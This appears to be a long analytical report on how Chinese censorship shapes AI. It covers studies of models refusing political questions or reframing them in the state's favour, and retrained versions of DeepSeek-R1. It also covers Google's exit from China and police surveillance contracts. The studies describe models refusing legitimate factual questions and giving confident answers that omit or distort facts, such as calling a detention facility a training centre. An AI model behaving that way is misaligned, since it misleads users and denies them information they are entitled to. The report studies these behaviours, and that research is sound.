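Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in most cases 100 times each. They drew the questions from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the state had blocked. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer 60 per cent of the time (BaiChuan), 36 per cent (DeepSeek), 32 per cent (Ernie Bot) and 10 per cent (ChatGLM). The five American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent of the time.

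Some answers were worse than refusals because they were false or left out important facts. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. An answer about internet censorship left out the Great Firewall. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, against 6 to 10 per cent for OpenAI's models. Part of this is ordinary error, since all models sometimes invent facts about people they know little about. BaiChuan, which refused most often, had one of the lowest rates of complete inaccuracy among the Chinese models, about 8 per cent. A model that refuses more has fewer chances to give a false answer, so a low inaccuracy rate may reflect a high refusal rate.

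Chinese training text or weaker engineering could also produce such gaps, so Pan and Xu made two comparisons to test this. On 30 less sensitive questions about China, the gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller. The difference in a model's refusal rate between English and Chinese questions was also much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. Both results suggest that companies restrict political answers deliberately. But the models differ in many ways, and Pan and Xu say their study does not prove that regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM's low refusal rate, for example, could reflect the release of the tested version before the Interim Measures took effect, but the model's academic origins might explain it equally well.

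Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked DeepSeek-R1 to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China. Four requests produced an error message and eight a blank reply. In another 72 cases the model reasoned about the topic, but its final answer contained none of the topic's key words. These failures affected 13 per cent of the topics and were most common in law, politics and history. None occurred among the 22 topics in technology and science or the 15 on the environment and rural life.

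For *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and that other models did not treat as harmful. In 97.3 per cent of cases R1 skipped its usual step-by-step reasoning and gave a stock statement favourable to China, and in the rest it refused outright. It did this even when they ran a downloaded copy, so DeepSeek must have trained at least some of the censorship into the weights. They kept only prompts that triggered censorship, so their figures don't show how often R1 censors its answers.

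Estimates of how often R1 censors its answers depend heavily on the questions asked and the definition of censorship. Qiu and colleagues put the figure at 13 per cent, while the American AI search company Perplexity found that R1 censored about 85 per cent of the sensitive questions in Perplexity's test. Perplexity chose subjects that China frequently censors, whereas many of Qiu and colleagues' 646 topics were evidently not sensitive to DeepSeek. Qiu and colleagues also counted an answer as suppressed only if it dropped every key word, so an official statement about Taiwan would not count as long as it mentioned Taiwan.

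Counting refusals has become less useful as models have improved. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that can interpret pictures, seven of them Chinese, on 200 pictures with politically sensitive themes. Across 21,708 trials in Chinese and English, another AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged whether each response refused and, separately, whether it advanced the Chinese government's account of the subject. One response presented a column of tanks on Beijing's Chang'an Avenue as a military parade, and another called a detention facility a vocational training centre.

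Four of the models were successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen.

| Model | Refused | Advanced the official account | Typical answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% | 203 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% | 328 |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% | 893 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% | 806 |

Between the first and last generations of Alibaba's models, refusals fell by about half and official framing rose almost sevenfold. Counting only refusals would suggest that Alibaba was loosening its controls. The change is also worse for users, because they can see a refusal and look elsewhere but have no reason to doubt a fluent answer.

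The rise may be partly a side effect of longer answers, which have more room for an official phrase. The four models also differ in size, and the last has a different architecture. Three human experts agreed only loosely on what counted as official framing, and the AI judge missed more than half of the cases that most of the experts identified, so the true rates are probably higher. Across all nine models, the Chinese ones advanced the official account about three times as often as the others with Claude as the judge, but only 1.6 times as often with GPT-5.5. All nine were small, downloadable models, so the figures may not apply to the strongest Chinese systems.

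CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has tested larger models. According to its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as American models. In its *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, a Moonshot AI model from November 2025 agreed with about 26 per cent of official talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI expanded its set of questions between the two evaluations, so their scores are not comparable.

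A model can do better in Chinese than in English. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan, and DeepSeek's chat model passed five in Chinese but only one in English. Ko used the traditional characters common in Taiwan, which may have led the model to draw on different training text. The test is tiny, and its author is a Taiwanese legislator. To pass, a model also had to acknowledge the sovereignty of the Republic of China, Taiwan's official name, so the scores partly measure agreement with a political position.

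Models from outside China also leave things out. Noels and colleagues analysed 156,486 descriptions of political figures by models from several countries and found some censorship everywhere, usually fitted to the developer's home audience. Their definition of censorship includes unintentional omissions.

### Retraining DeepSeek-R1 in both directions

In September 2025 Huawei and Zhejiang University announced DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of R1 they had retrained without DeepSeek's involvement. Huawei called it "nearly 100% successful" in preventing discussion of politically sensitive topics, Baptista reported. The company claimed the model had lost only about 1 per cent of its speed and capability, according to Gizmodo.

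Huawei's figure is hard to check. On the project's public code page, *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架*, Zhejiang University and Huawei state that the model kept its reasoning performance, but they list no scores.

The developers also trained the model to avoid toxic speech and incitement to illegal behaviour, according to Jackson (2025), in *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules*, so political filtering might account for only part of the 1 per cent loss. But R1 already censored many political questions before Huawei began, so the experiment shows only the loss from adding more filtering. The full loss from political filtering could be larger.

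Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 without the political refusals. Its experts identified about 300 topics that China censors, and its team trained R1 on factual answers to 40,000 questions about them, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Human and AI judges rated answers to 1,000 sensitive prompts and found no censorship in the new model.

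If political training had been holding R1 back generally, removing its effects should have raised the model's other scores. Perplexity's *R1 1776* reports that the two versions performed on a par, differing by a few tenths of a percentage point on tests of general knowledge, reading and mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, R1 1776 scored 79.8 per cent and the original 80.96. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so this gap is about a third of one problem and could easily be chance.

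The nearest thing to an outside check on R1 1776 comes from Microsoft, which has a rival model. Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues at the company report that Microsoft retrained R1 with about 350,000 examples on blocked topics and 110,000 on safety. On 3,300 prompts in 11 languages, Microsoft's version answered 99.3 per cent and R1 1776 answered 99.1. *MAI-DS-R1*, the description that accompanies Microsoft's model, reports that R1 1776 was slightly weaker than Microsoft's version in general ability, with a "significant regression" on a mathematics test in Chinese.

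| Version of R1 | Political filtering | Reported ability compared with R1 | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Safe | Increased | About 1 per cent lower | Huawei |
| R1 1776 | Refusals removed | Nearly the same; 1.2 points lower on the AIME | Perplexity |
| R1 1776 | Refusals removed | Much weaker on a Chinese-language mathematics test | Microsoft |
| MAI-DS-R1 | Refusals removed | The same | Microsoft |

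Microsoft's version did well on the Chinese mathematics test, so removing the refusals does not in itself damage that skill. Perplexity's choice of training examples is a more likely cause of the damage to its version. Small losses appeared both when developers added filtering and when they removed it, which suggests that retraining itself causes them. That is reassuring about the effect of political refusals on performance, although every figure comes from a company with a model to promote.

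The experiments provide little evidence about filtering at other stages. Perplexity and Microsoft both started from R1's weights, so any knowledge that DeepSeek had excluded from pre-training was still missing, except where their new examples supplied it. The experiments also don't measure the staff time spent preparing for the official review.

### How much does the missing text matter?

A rough calculation suggests that filtering Chinese political text removes very little data. Suppose one Chinese page in 20 were politically unacceptable. Qian puts the Chinese share of web content at 1.1 per cent, so deleting all those pages would remove 0.055 per cent of the web, or about one page in 1,800. Chinese developers probably train on a higher proportion of Chinese text than the web contains, but even if it were ten times as high, the loss would be only about half of one per cent.

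If data is holding Chinese models back, a shortage of the specialised data used in post-training is a more likely reason than censorship. China's industry for producing such data is at a very early stage compared with America's, according to Qian, and Chinese laboratories still buy the data.

The calculation assumes that developers filter only Chinese text. A rule that covered all training data, as the April 2023 draft would have done, would also apply to English-language news, history and discussion forums, so it would be much harder to comply with and would remove much more text. The calculation also counts every page equally. Much of the detail about Chinese courts, officials and local protests exists mainly in Chinese, so deleting a tiny share of all text could remove most of what a model might have learned about them.

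Censorship can affect a model even if its developer filters nothing, because it shapes the text the model learns from. In 2021, the political scientists Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts compared word associations that a program learned from Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese online encyclopedia, with those it learned from Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. The associations differed for ideas such as democracy and freedom and for people and events in Chinese history. Pan and Xu cite Yang and Roberts's later article, *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023), for the point that a state can influence a model indirectly through the text it learns from.

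More recent work finds the same influence in modern models. According to Fortune (2026), a study of Chinese media in *Nature* identified more than three million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open collection of training text. Liu and colleagues cite research in which exposure to state-controlled media led models to portray the institutions and leaders promoted by those media more favourably. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, a 2025 study, found censorship bias in every model it tested. The program it used to distinguish sanitised from unsanitised text was 91 per cent accurate, so some individual judgements were wrong.

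Yang and Roberts make a strong argument about what models say, but it is weak as an account of how far China trails. Censored text changes which facts and opinions a model learns, but this research does not show that it makes the model worse at reasoning. American developers train on much the same internet. To the extent that Chinese state media distorts their models too, it lowers the quality of both countries' AI without widening the gap between them.

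### Why mathematics and coding scores miss the loss

Mathematics and programming benchmarks contain nothing a Chinese censor would want to remove. In CAISI's tests, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1 per cent on a 2025 mathematics competition, the best result of the seven models compared, including OpenAI's GPT-5. Kimi was about as censored in Chinese as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. R1-0528 had scored 87.6 per cent on the mathematics test, up from 75.0 per cent for the original R1.

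General knowledge tests are only slightly better at detecting the loss. If five questions on a 1,000-question test were about subjects that China censors, a model that refused all five would lose half a percentage point. Changing the instructions or software can shift the score by more than that. A model that gave false answers to all five would lose the same half point, although users would be worse off.

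The topics in Qiu and colleagues' audit suggest that people who ask about history, law or current politics notice the difference much more. A student who asks about Liu Xiaobo may be told that he was a Japanese scientist. A lawyer or journalist who works on China may get an official summary that omits the contested facts. A programmer may never encounter the filtering, which helps to explain why it has not kept customers away. NIST reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000 per cent between January and September 2025. An earlier assessment, ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, found that leading Chinese models were close behind ChatGPT on questions that did not trigger censorship.

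Giving models the same task in different political settings could show what they lose to political filtering. Liu and colleagues asked models for help with political activities set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Chinese models refused more often when the setting was China. They were also more likely to refuse to help organise people than to help express an opinion, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. The models could often tell criticism from organising but still refused some plain criticism, so their training kept them from using an ability they had.

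Researchers could measure ability rather than refusal by setting tasks such as summarising a court case or explaining the causes of a protest, and scoring each answer against a list of facts agreed in advance. Suppose a Chinese model gets 80 per cent of the facts right for foreign cases and 50 per cent for Chinese ones, while an American model gets 80 and 70. The American model's ten-point drop reflects how much harder the Chinese cases are for a model without Chinese political filtering. Subtracting it from the Chinese model's 30-point drop gives an estimated 20-point loss from filtering. This difference-in-differences calculation would understate the loss if censored Chinese text had also lowered the American model's scores on Chinese cases.

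People or carefully checked AI judges would need to do the scoring, because software that looks for apologies and other signs of refusal misses most distortion. In Yang and colleagues' trials, such software caught 73 per cent of explicit refusals but only 4.6 per cent of the answers that advanced the official account. The test should also report refusals, omissions and false statements separately, because a developer could otherwise improve its score by replacing refusals with confident answers that are partly wrong.

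## Google's departure from China and scientific output

Political filtering changes a model's output, while blocks on foreign websites make it harder for the scientists and engineers who might build models to find out what others have done. The best-studied case is China's loss of Google. At the end of 2009, Google had about 40 per cent of the mainland search market and Baidu had 58 per cent (Hussinger and Palladini, 2024, *Information Accessibility and Knowledge Creation*). In a *Nature* survey of almost 800 Chinese researchers just before Google left, more than 80 per cent said they used its search engine to look for academic papers.

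### The breaks of 2010 and 2014

Google entered mainland China in 2006 and censored its results as the government required. In January 2010 it decided to stop censoring, after a cyberattack from China and the discovery that hackers had been routinely breaking into the accounts of dozens of human rights activists. On 23 March it began sending mainland users to its Hong Kong site, which the Chinese government blocked a week later. Google ended the automatic redirection on 30 June. From then on, people on the mainland found it very hard to search with Google, although its maps, music and shopping services stayed available until at least 2012.

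The second break came on 1 June 2014, when China blocked Google and all its affiliated services. Many people expected the block to be temporary, like earlier ones, but it lasted.

Researchers treat both dates as natural experiments, meaning events that affect some people and not others for reasons unrelated to the outcome being studied. Google and the Chinese government were arguing about censorship and hacking, and neither was trying to change how many papers Chinese scientists wrote. Hong Kong and Taiwan kept Google throughout, so they serve as a comparison. The 2010 break was only partly a state block, because Google chose to leave rather than keep censoring. It measures what happened when a content rule drove a foreign service away.

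### Economists, firms and inventors

Hussinger and Palladini studied economists because economists need little equipment and publish almost entirely in journals, so a loss of information should show up in their papers. The study tracked English-language articles from 2007 to 2017 by 1,141 economists at mainland universities and 1,004 in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Everyone in the sample stayed in the same region and published at least once both before and after Google's departure.

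Mainland economists' output of papers fell by 28 per cent and their citations by 30 per cent relative to economists in Hong Kong and Taiwan, with credit for each paper split among its authors. The fall in output was only about 0.08 of a paper per person per year, because the average economist in the sample produced about a quarter of a paper a year on this measure.

Mainland authors' references to papers under three years old also fell more than those of the comparison group, which fits the idea that they were becoming less aware of new research. Economists with foreign co-authors lost less (20 per cent of papers and 22 per cent of citations), probably because colleagues abroad could tell them what was new.

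The quarter of economists whose earlier papers were cited most had the largest losses, at 39.5 per cent of their papers and 37.5 per cent of their citations. The least-cited quarter lost 20 per cent of their papers and no measurable share of their citations. But the sample leaves out anyone who moved between regions or also held a post elsewhere, so the most successful economists may be missing. Hussinger and Palladini found no effect among authors who had published in the leading economics journals, all of whom had foreign co-authors, but they had only about 300 yearly observations and could easily have missed one.

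In *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation*, Kong, Lin and colleagues (2022) compared Chinese firms that had cited foreign patents before Google's exit with firms that had not, reasoning that the first group had more to lose. After the exit, the first group produced fewer patents, which were also weaker and cited fewer foreign patents. The effect was larger in industries where foreign technology dominated and for firms with few other sources of foreign information.

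The online appendix to *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation* reports a check that dates Google's exit to 2012 instead of 2010. In that check, based on 4,146 yearly observations, exposed firms' patenting fell by about 29 per cent relative to the others. Among independent inventors, who work for no firm or institution, those who had cited foreign patents became about four percentage points less likely to file a successful application in a given year. In the appendix's example searches for an American patent number, Google returned pages about the patent, while Baidu returned a parcel tracking number on one occasion and a currency conversion on another.

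*Shadow of the great firewall* (Zheng and Wang, 2020) examines the effect of the 2014 block. It matches patents that mainland inventors filed in the United States with similar patents from inventors in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore. After the block, mainland inventors drew on nearer and more familiar knowledge, and the economic value of their inventions fell by around 8 per cent, or $57,000, relative to the comparison group.

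The papers and databases were still online, so Zheng and Wang argue that Google does more than make information easier to reach. In their view, it also helps people notice and absorb ideas from outside their field, and without it people search closer to that field. Zheng and Wang found that losing Google had a weaker effect on inventors with large networks of collaborators and a stronger one in technologies close to science.

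| Study | Break | Affected group | Comparison group | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hussinger and Palladini | 2010 | Economists on the mainland | Economists in Hong Kong and Taiwan | Papers −28%, citations −30% |
| Kong and colleagues | 2010 | Chinese firms that had cited foreign patents | Other Chinese firms | Patents about −29% in one check |
| Zheng and Wang | 2014 | Mainland inventors with American patents | Matched inventors in five nearby economies | Value of inventions about −8% |

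### Other explanations for the losses

All three studies found losses, even though they looked at different people and used different comparison groups, so it is unlikely that losing Google did no harm. The exact percentages are much less certain, and the 28 per cent figure for economists is probably too high.

Timing is one reason for doubt. Hussinger and Palladini estimated the loss of papers separately for each year, relative to 2010.

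| | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of papers | 27% | 34% | 25% | 41% | 18% | 28% | 14% |

A paper published in early 2011 was mostly written before Google left. Hussinger and Palladini reply that less prestigious journals can review a paper in about six months, and that authors often look for new material in late rounds of review. This may explain some of the drop, but a fall of 27 per cent in the first year could also reflect some other change in Chinese economics around 2010. They know of no major policy change at the time, though they accept that smaller ones may have mattered.

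Hussinger and Palladini's sample may also exaggerate the loss. Economists enter the data in the year of their first paper, so each has at least one paper in that year. Mainland economists had entered later, with an average of 2.4 years of data before the break against 3.1 for the comparison group. The guaranteed first paper therefore raises the mainland group's average before the break by more, which makes its later output look worse. The loss is still about 31 per cent when Hussinger and Palladini allow for career length, but they use a smooth curve, which fits a one-year spike poorly.

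Another method, which gives more weight to comparison economists whose earlier record resembled that of the mainland group, produced a loss of 0.037 papers a year. This was about half the main estimate but still statistically significant.

Hong Kong and Taiwan are reasonable comparisons because they share a language and much academic contact with the mainland, but their universities were not changing in the same way. Mainland economists who began to write more in Chinese would appear less productive, since the data include only English-language journals. Output in the two groups did follow similar paths from 2007 to 2009, but that check covers only three years, and its margins of error are too wide to rule out a difference of 10 or 15 per cent.

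Kong and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing Chinese firms with one another and controlling for anything that affected a whole industry or province in a given year. But firms that cited foreign patents were probably more advanced to begin with. If other firms were already catching up, the gap would have narrowed even without any harm from Google's exit.

Google's role in the effect of the 2014 block is hard to separate from that of the other sites blocked in the same wave, and Zheng and Wang say Google had already become less popular on the mainland after 2010. This matters little for judging information blocks in general, but it means the 8 per cent cannot be attributed to Google alone.

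In 2018 the Trump administration began its China Initiative, which complicated joint research between the United States and China and reduced its funding. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) found in *Scientific Isolation?* that the initiative lowered the quality of publications by Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans, compared with those who had worked with Europeans. Sun's comparison of Chinese and American research runs to 2020, so some of the 22 per cent fall she attributes to the Great Firewall may be due to American policy.

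### Getting round the block

Some researchers reach blocked sites through virtual private networks (VPNs). Tsinghua University biologist Jose Pastor-Pareja told the South China Morning Post that he used Google "every 10 minutes" (Sarah Zheng, *VPN crackdown an ‘unthinkable’ trial by firewall for China’s research world*). Scholars Zheng interviewed feared that new restrictions on VPNs would drive researchers abroad.

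Most people in China did not have regular access to sites blocked by the firewall. In a 2015 survey of 371 staff and students at Tsinghua, one of the country's best universities, 26 per cent said they could regularly get past the firewall with a VPN, and none of the common methods worked well. Sun reports that in 2018 only 5 per cent of urban residents had tried to get past it. The penalties range from a fine of 100 yuan to five years in prison, though most users face nothing close to the maximum.

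VPNs make the average loss smaller than the loss to someone who was completely cut off. If a quarter of mainland economists had escaped the block entirely, for example, a 28 per cent average loss would mean the rest lost about 37 per cent.

The state also grants exceptions to particular institutions. According to Sun, New York University's Shanghai campus can reach sites that are blocked elsewhere, and Schwarzman College at Tsinghua, which an American financier endowed, builds VPN access into its network, which other Tsinghua students do not get. She argues that foreign funders and partners win these exceptions because they can threaten to withdraw money, which Chinese researchers cannot do.

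Hussinger and Palladini found that economists at universities in the state's two main excellence programmes lost as much as those elsewhere, although elite universities might also be expected to have better access. They found no extra loss in provinces with their own web filters, whereas Kong and colleagues found that firms in such regions lost more.

### From economists to AI researchers

None of the three studies covers AI, and nobody appears to have published a comparable estimate of what AI researchers lose when they cannot reach a foreign tool. Their tools also face different obstacles. arXiv, the open server where they post most new papers, and GitHub have generally stayed reachable from the mainland, though GitHub can be slow. Hugging Face became unreachable without a VPN in 2023, and developers turned to copies of it and to domestic equivalents such as Alibaba's ModelScope. The state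 blocks ChatGPT, but OpenAI also declines to serve the mainland, so Chinese researchers would not have had ordinary access even without the firewall.

Researchers disagree about which fields lose most. Hussinger and Palladini suspect that the laboratory sciences lose more than economics, because laboratory scientists also need to hear about new equipment. Sun expects the largest losses in fields that produce knowledge mainly by reading, and smaller ones in fields that run experiments. AI research relies heavily on experiments such as training runs, which a block on websites doesn't slow down.

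The open server protects researchers less than it seems to. The inventors in Zheng and Wang's study searched more narrowly after losing Google, even though foreign papers remained online. The study's other results have mixed implications for AI. The damage was worse in fields close to science, as AI is, but milder for people with large international networks, which AI researchers often have. AI researchers also need a general search engine less than economists do, because a few conferences and one server carry most of the new work.

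My best guess would be an effect well below 28 per cent, but no one has measured it.

Domestic chatbots may shrink it further, because they learn from much the same English-language internet and can summarise foreign work for someone who cannot search for it. Sun raises the possibility that generative AI makes innovation depend more on data and less on knowledge. The data Chinese firms gain from blocking could then offset some of the harm, though she notes that the resulting work might be less novel.

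### Academic freedom and patents

States can also limit researchers in ways other than blocking websites. Audretsch, Fisch and colleagues (2024), in *Academic freedom and innovation*, tested the general effect of such limits using patent records from 157 countries between 1900 and 2015. They measured academic freedom on a scale from 0 to 1, combining the judgements of more than 2,000 experts on factors such as the freedom to choose research topics and the absence of surveillance on campus.

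A rise of one standard deviation, about 0.32 on that scale, was associated with 41 per cent more patent applications two years later and 29 per cent more citations to a country's patents. The estimate for applications falls to about 32 per cent with controls for income, population and migration.

Rich, well-run countries tend to have both free universities and many patents, so the link between academic freedom and patents could have another cause. Comparing each country with itself over time removes permanent differences but not those that change slowly, such as the quality of courts or schools. Audretsch and colleagues therefore used earlier levels of democracy or academic freedom to predict current academic freedom, and estimated the effect from the predicted part alone. This guards against the possibility that innovation drives freedom. The method works only if past democracy affects patents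 solely through academic freedom, and they acknowledge that the evidence on this is mixed. The estimated effects on citations also range from 54 to 216 per cent, which suggests that they include the effects of other factors.

Even taken at face value, the study gives little reason to expect China to fall behind the United States. China's score was far lower than America's in 2021, at below 0.25, but it had fallen less since 2011, by 0.12 compared with 0.15. On the main estimate, those declines would leave patent applications about 12 per cent lower in China and 15 per cent lower in the United States than they would otherwise have been.

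### Growth and loss at the same time

China became the largest publisher of AI papers during the years in which these studies find losses. Both can be true, because a country's output can grow quickly and still be lower than it would have been without the blocks.

Much of the growth came from new researchers, whom Hussinger and Palladini's study of economists excludes by design. They dropped 39,508 authors who had not published both before and after the break. If every researcher in a country published 28 per cent less but the number of researchers doubled, total output would still rise by 44 per cent.

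The spread of the internet in China was another source of growth. Hoberg, Li and Phillips found that as Chinese companies could gather more knowledge online, they patented more, and their new patents often cited those of American competitors. Although some foreign sites were blocked, many more people gained access to the rest as the network spread.

Suppose that a country publishes 1,000 AI papers a year and that, without blocks, the number would grow by 15 per cent annually. After ten years it would publish about 4,050. If blocks reduced its output by a constant 28 per cent, it would publish about 2,900, nearly three times the starting figure, and would reach 4,050 about two years and four months late. A 10 per cent reduction would delay it by about nine months. In either case, the published totals alone would show rapid growth.

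The delay stays the same size only if the loss is constant. The loss keeps increasing if blocks slow growth every year, and disappears if researchers adapt. The loss among economists had shrunk to 14 per cent by 2017 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, which suggests that they adapted. Kong and colleagues, however, describe the loss among firms that relied on foreign knowledge as persistent.

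## Surveillance contracts and Chinese AI firms

Website blocks keep information from Chinese researchers, but the Chinese state also gives some companies information that nobody else has. Police forces hired firms to build facial-recognition systems that could identify people on the street, and let them work with surveillance video. The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman have used these firms to make the strongest case that political control can speed up AI. A state could have surveillance without content control, or the reverse, but in China both help the Communist Party stay in power, and gains from one could offset losses from the other.

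The economists published two studies based on the same records. They identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms and searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. The police or another security agency hired one of the firms in 28,023 of these contracts. To measure output, the economists counted the new software and major upgrades that each firm registered with the government, as the law requires. A program sorted the products by intended customer, classing a traffic-monitoring system as government software, for example, and a recognition system for shops as commercial. It was right about 72 per cent of the time.

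### Unrest and police purchases

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) shows that Chinese police buy more facial recognition after local unrest. The researchers matched 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, drawn from a database of news reports, to police purchases in each prefecture, the level of government below the province. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, about 18 events in a quarter, police purchases rose by 0.20 standard deviations the next quarter, or roughly 0.7 contracts against an average of 1.7. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that the police were responding to it.

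A booming city might have both more protests and a richer police force, so Beraja and colleagues controlled for local income, population and government revenue. They also estimated the effect using only the unrest that local weather could predict on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. This raised the estimate to between 0.35 and 0.38, but the method splits the data at random, and the median estimate over 100 splits was 0.24. The simple estimate of 0.20 is therefore safer.

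The purchases also seemed to reduce unrest. Weather that usually brings unrest had about a quarter less effect where the police had accumulated one standard deviation more facial-recognition AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference. If the police see the same results, they have a reason to keep buying.

### Software after a police contract

Beraja and colleagues followed firms that won their first police contract in a prefecture where unrest had been above the median in the previous quarter. They call these contracts politically motivated, although they infer the motive from the timing. Within two years the firms had released about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 per cent. About half of the extra products were commercial. The firms' output had not been growing unusually fast before the contract.

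Any government contract might help a firm by giving it money or connections. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared the police contractors with firms whose first contract came from another public body in places with similar levels of unrest. The police contractors still released 9.8 more products. Adjusting for firm size and contract value reduced the difference to 4.0, which was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. When they used weather to predict unrest, a gain of about four products remained after the same adjustment.

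Adjusting for contract value may remove too much of the effect, because the money is one of the ways contracts help firms. But to the extent that the money explains the gain, a government could get the same result by buying something other than surveillance.

The evidence on exports is weaker. Firms with these police contracts were three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms with other government contracts, but only 1 per cent of them exported between 2014 and 2021. Many of the recorded deals came from a bibliography of governments' purchases of surveillance technology, so they are weak evidence of demand from private customers. Chinese firms held the top four places in an American government test of facial-recognition accuracy, which is a better sign of quality.

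### What the video adds

Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, tried to separate the value of the data that firms get through surveillance contracts from the value of the contracts themselves. A 2018 contract with a city police force in Heilongjiang province required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. A firm can use such images to train software that tracks a person from one camera to another, then adapt the software to track shoppers through a store. The founder of a leading Chinese AI firm said in 2019 that government data were "the biggest source of data for AI firms like us".

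All the firms in the main comparison had won police contracts. Of these firms, 387 won their first contract from a prefecture with an above-median number of modern surveillance cameras per person, and 532 from one with fewer cameras. The economists compared the two groups' output using a form of difference-in-differences. Over three years, commercial output rose by about 5.8 products in the low-camera group and 7.7 in the high-camera group. The difference of 1.9 products (margin of error 0.8 to 2.9) is 20.2 per cent of what the firms had produced before. On these figures, the extra video explains about a quarter of the increase in the high-camera group.

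The table brings together the main results of the two studies.

| Firms studied | Compared with | Period | Extra commercial products | Extra government products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First police contract after unrest | Firms without a contract | 2 years | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| First police contract after unrest | First contract from another public body after unrest | 2 years | 5.5 | 2.2 (could be zero) |
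| The same, adjusted for firm size and contract value | The same | 2 years | 2.0 (could be zero) | −0.1 (could be zero) |
| First police contract, much video | First police contract, little video | 3 years | 1.9 | 2.9 |

The firms that got the most video were older and had more capital, about $35 million on average compared with $20 million for the other group. But the two groups' output followed similar paths before the contracts, so the first group was not already growing faster. The result also held when the economists adjusted for firms' age and funding, or left out contracts from Beijing and Shanghai.

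### How much this did for Chinese AI

If each of the 919 firms whose first contract came from the police had gained 5.1 commercial products, together they would have released about 4,700 extra products. This rough estimate is generous, because not all of these contracts followed unrest. Firms that never won a government contract released about 38,000 commercial products over the whole period, or 6.3 each, so the contracts would have added the equivalent of an eighth of those firms' output. That is a real boost but far from the main source of the industry's growth. The calculation also counts a minor shop application the same as a major advance. Beraja and colleagues say that most of the products are small inventions, and that they do not think China's AI innovation comes mainly from repression.

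Beraja and colleagues found no sign that the contracts harmed other facial recognition firms by drawing away staff and customers. Firms without contracts released about 24 more products in the two years after unrest in their home prefecture. That is more than twice the gain among contract winners, so it is hard to believe that the contracts caused it. Places with unrest may have been growing quickly for other reasons.

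They could not test whether surveillance work took engineers and investment away from other kinds of AI. Chinese start-ups received 48 per cent of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups in 2017, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and by the early 2020s SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk dominated the global market for facial recognition. But ChatGPT's release in 2022 made it clear that China was behind in language models. China's leaders had mostly thought of AI as a set of applications such as surveillance and speech recognition, so state demand may have pulled the industry towards computer vision. No one has measured whether it did, and developers in most other countries were also behind OpenAI.

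### Why repression can weaken AI

A camera records people's faces whatever they think of the government, but people choose what to write. The political scientist Eddie Yang argues that repression therefore damages the data a government needs to control speech. People who fear punishment hide their views, and censors delete much of the criticism that is still published, so an AI system trained on the resulting text has few examples of the dissent it is meant to detect.

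Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* reports that AI became less accurate at censorship as repression increased, above all during political crises. Censors most need the system during a crisis, which is also when people begin to write things they had kept to themselves. According to Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, Yang tested this using 10 million posts from the Chinese social media site Weibo and a model that a Chinese social media company had built to score political sensitivity.

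Adding more Weibo posts barely helped, since they had the same gaps. Adding Chinese-language Twitter posts, written without Chinese censorship, improved accuracy significantly. A censoring state therefore benefits from free speech elsewhere. This only partly solves the problem, because people on Weibo and WeChat use coded language that may not resemble what Chinese speakers write on foreign sites (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

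*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, describes a problem that any system for predicting threats would face even with better data. Officials have to decide how suspicious a person or post must look before they act. If they set the bar low, they punish harmless people and cause resentment, and if they set it high, they miss real threats. The article argues that China swings between the two.

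These findings do not contradict the facial-recognition studies, because Yang measured how well AI recognises forbidden speech, while Beraja and colleagues counted products that recognise faces. Yang's result is also about a government's ability to control people, and a country with poor censorship software could still have excellent AI for everything else. The result would matter for general progress only if the same gaps made models worse at other tasks. The retraining experiments with DeepSeek-R1 suggest that political refusals, at least, have little effect on mathematics or general knowledge.

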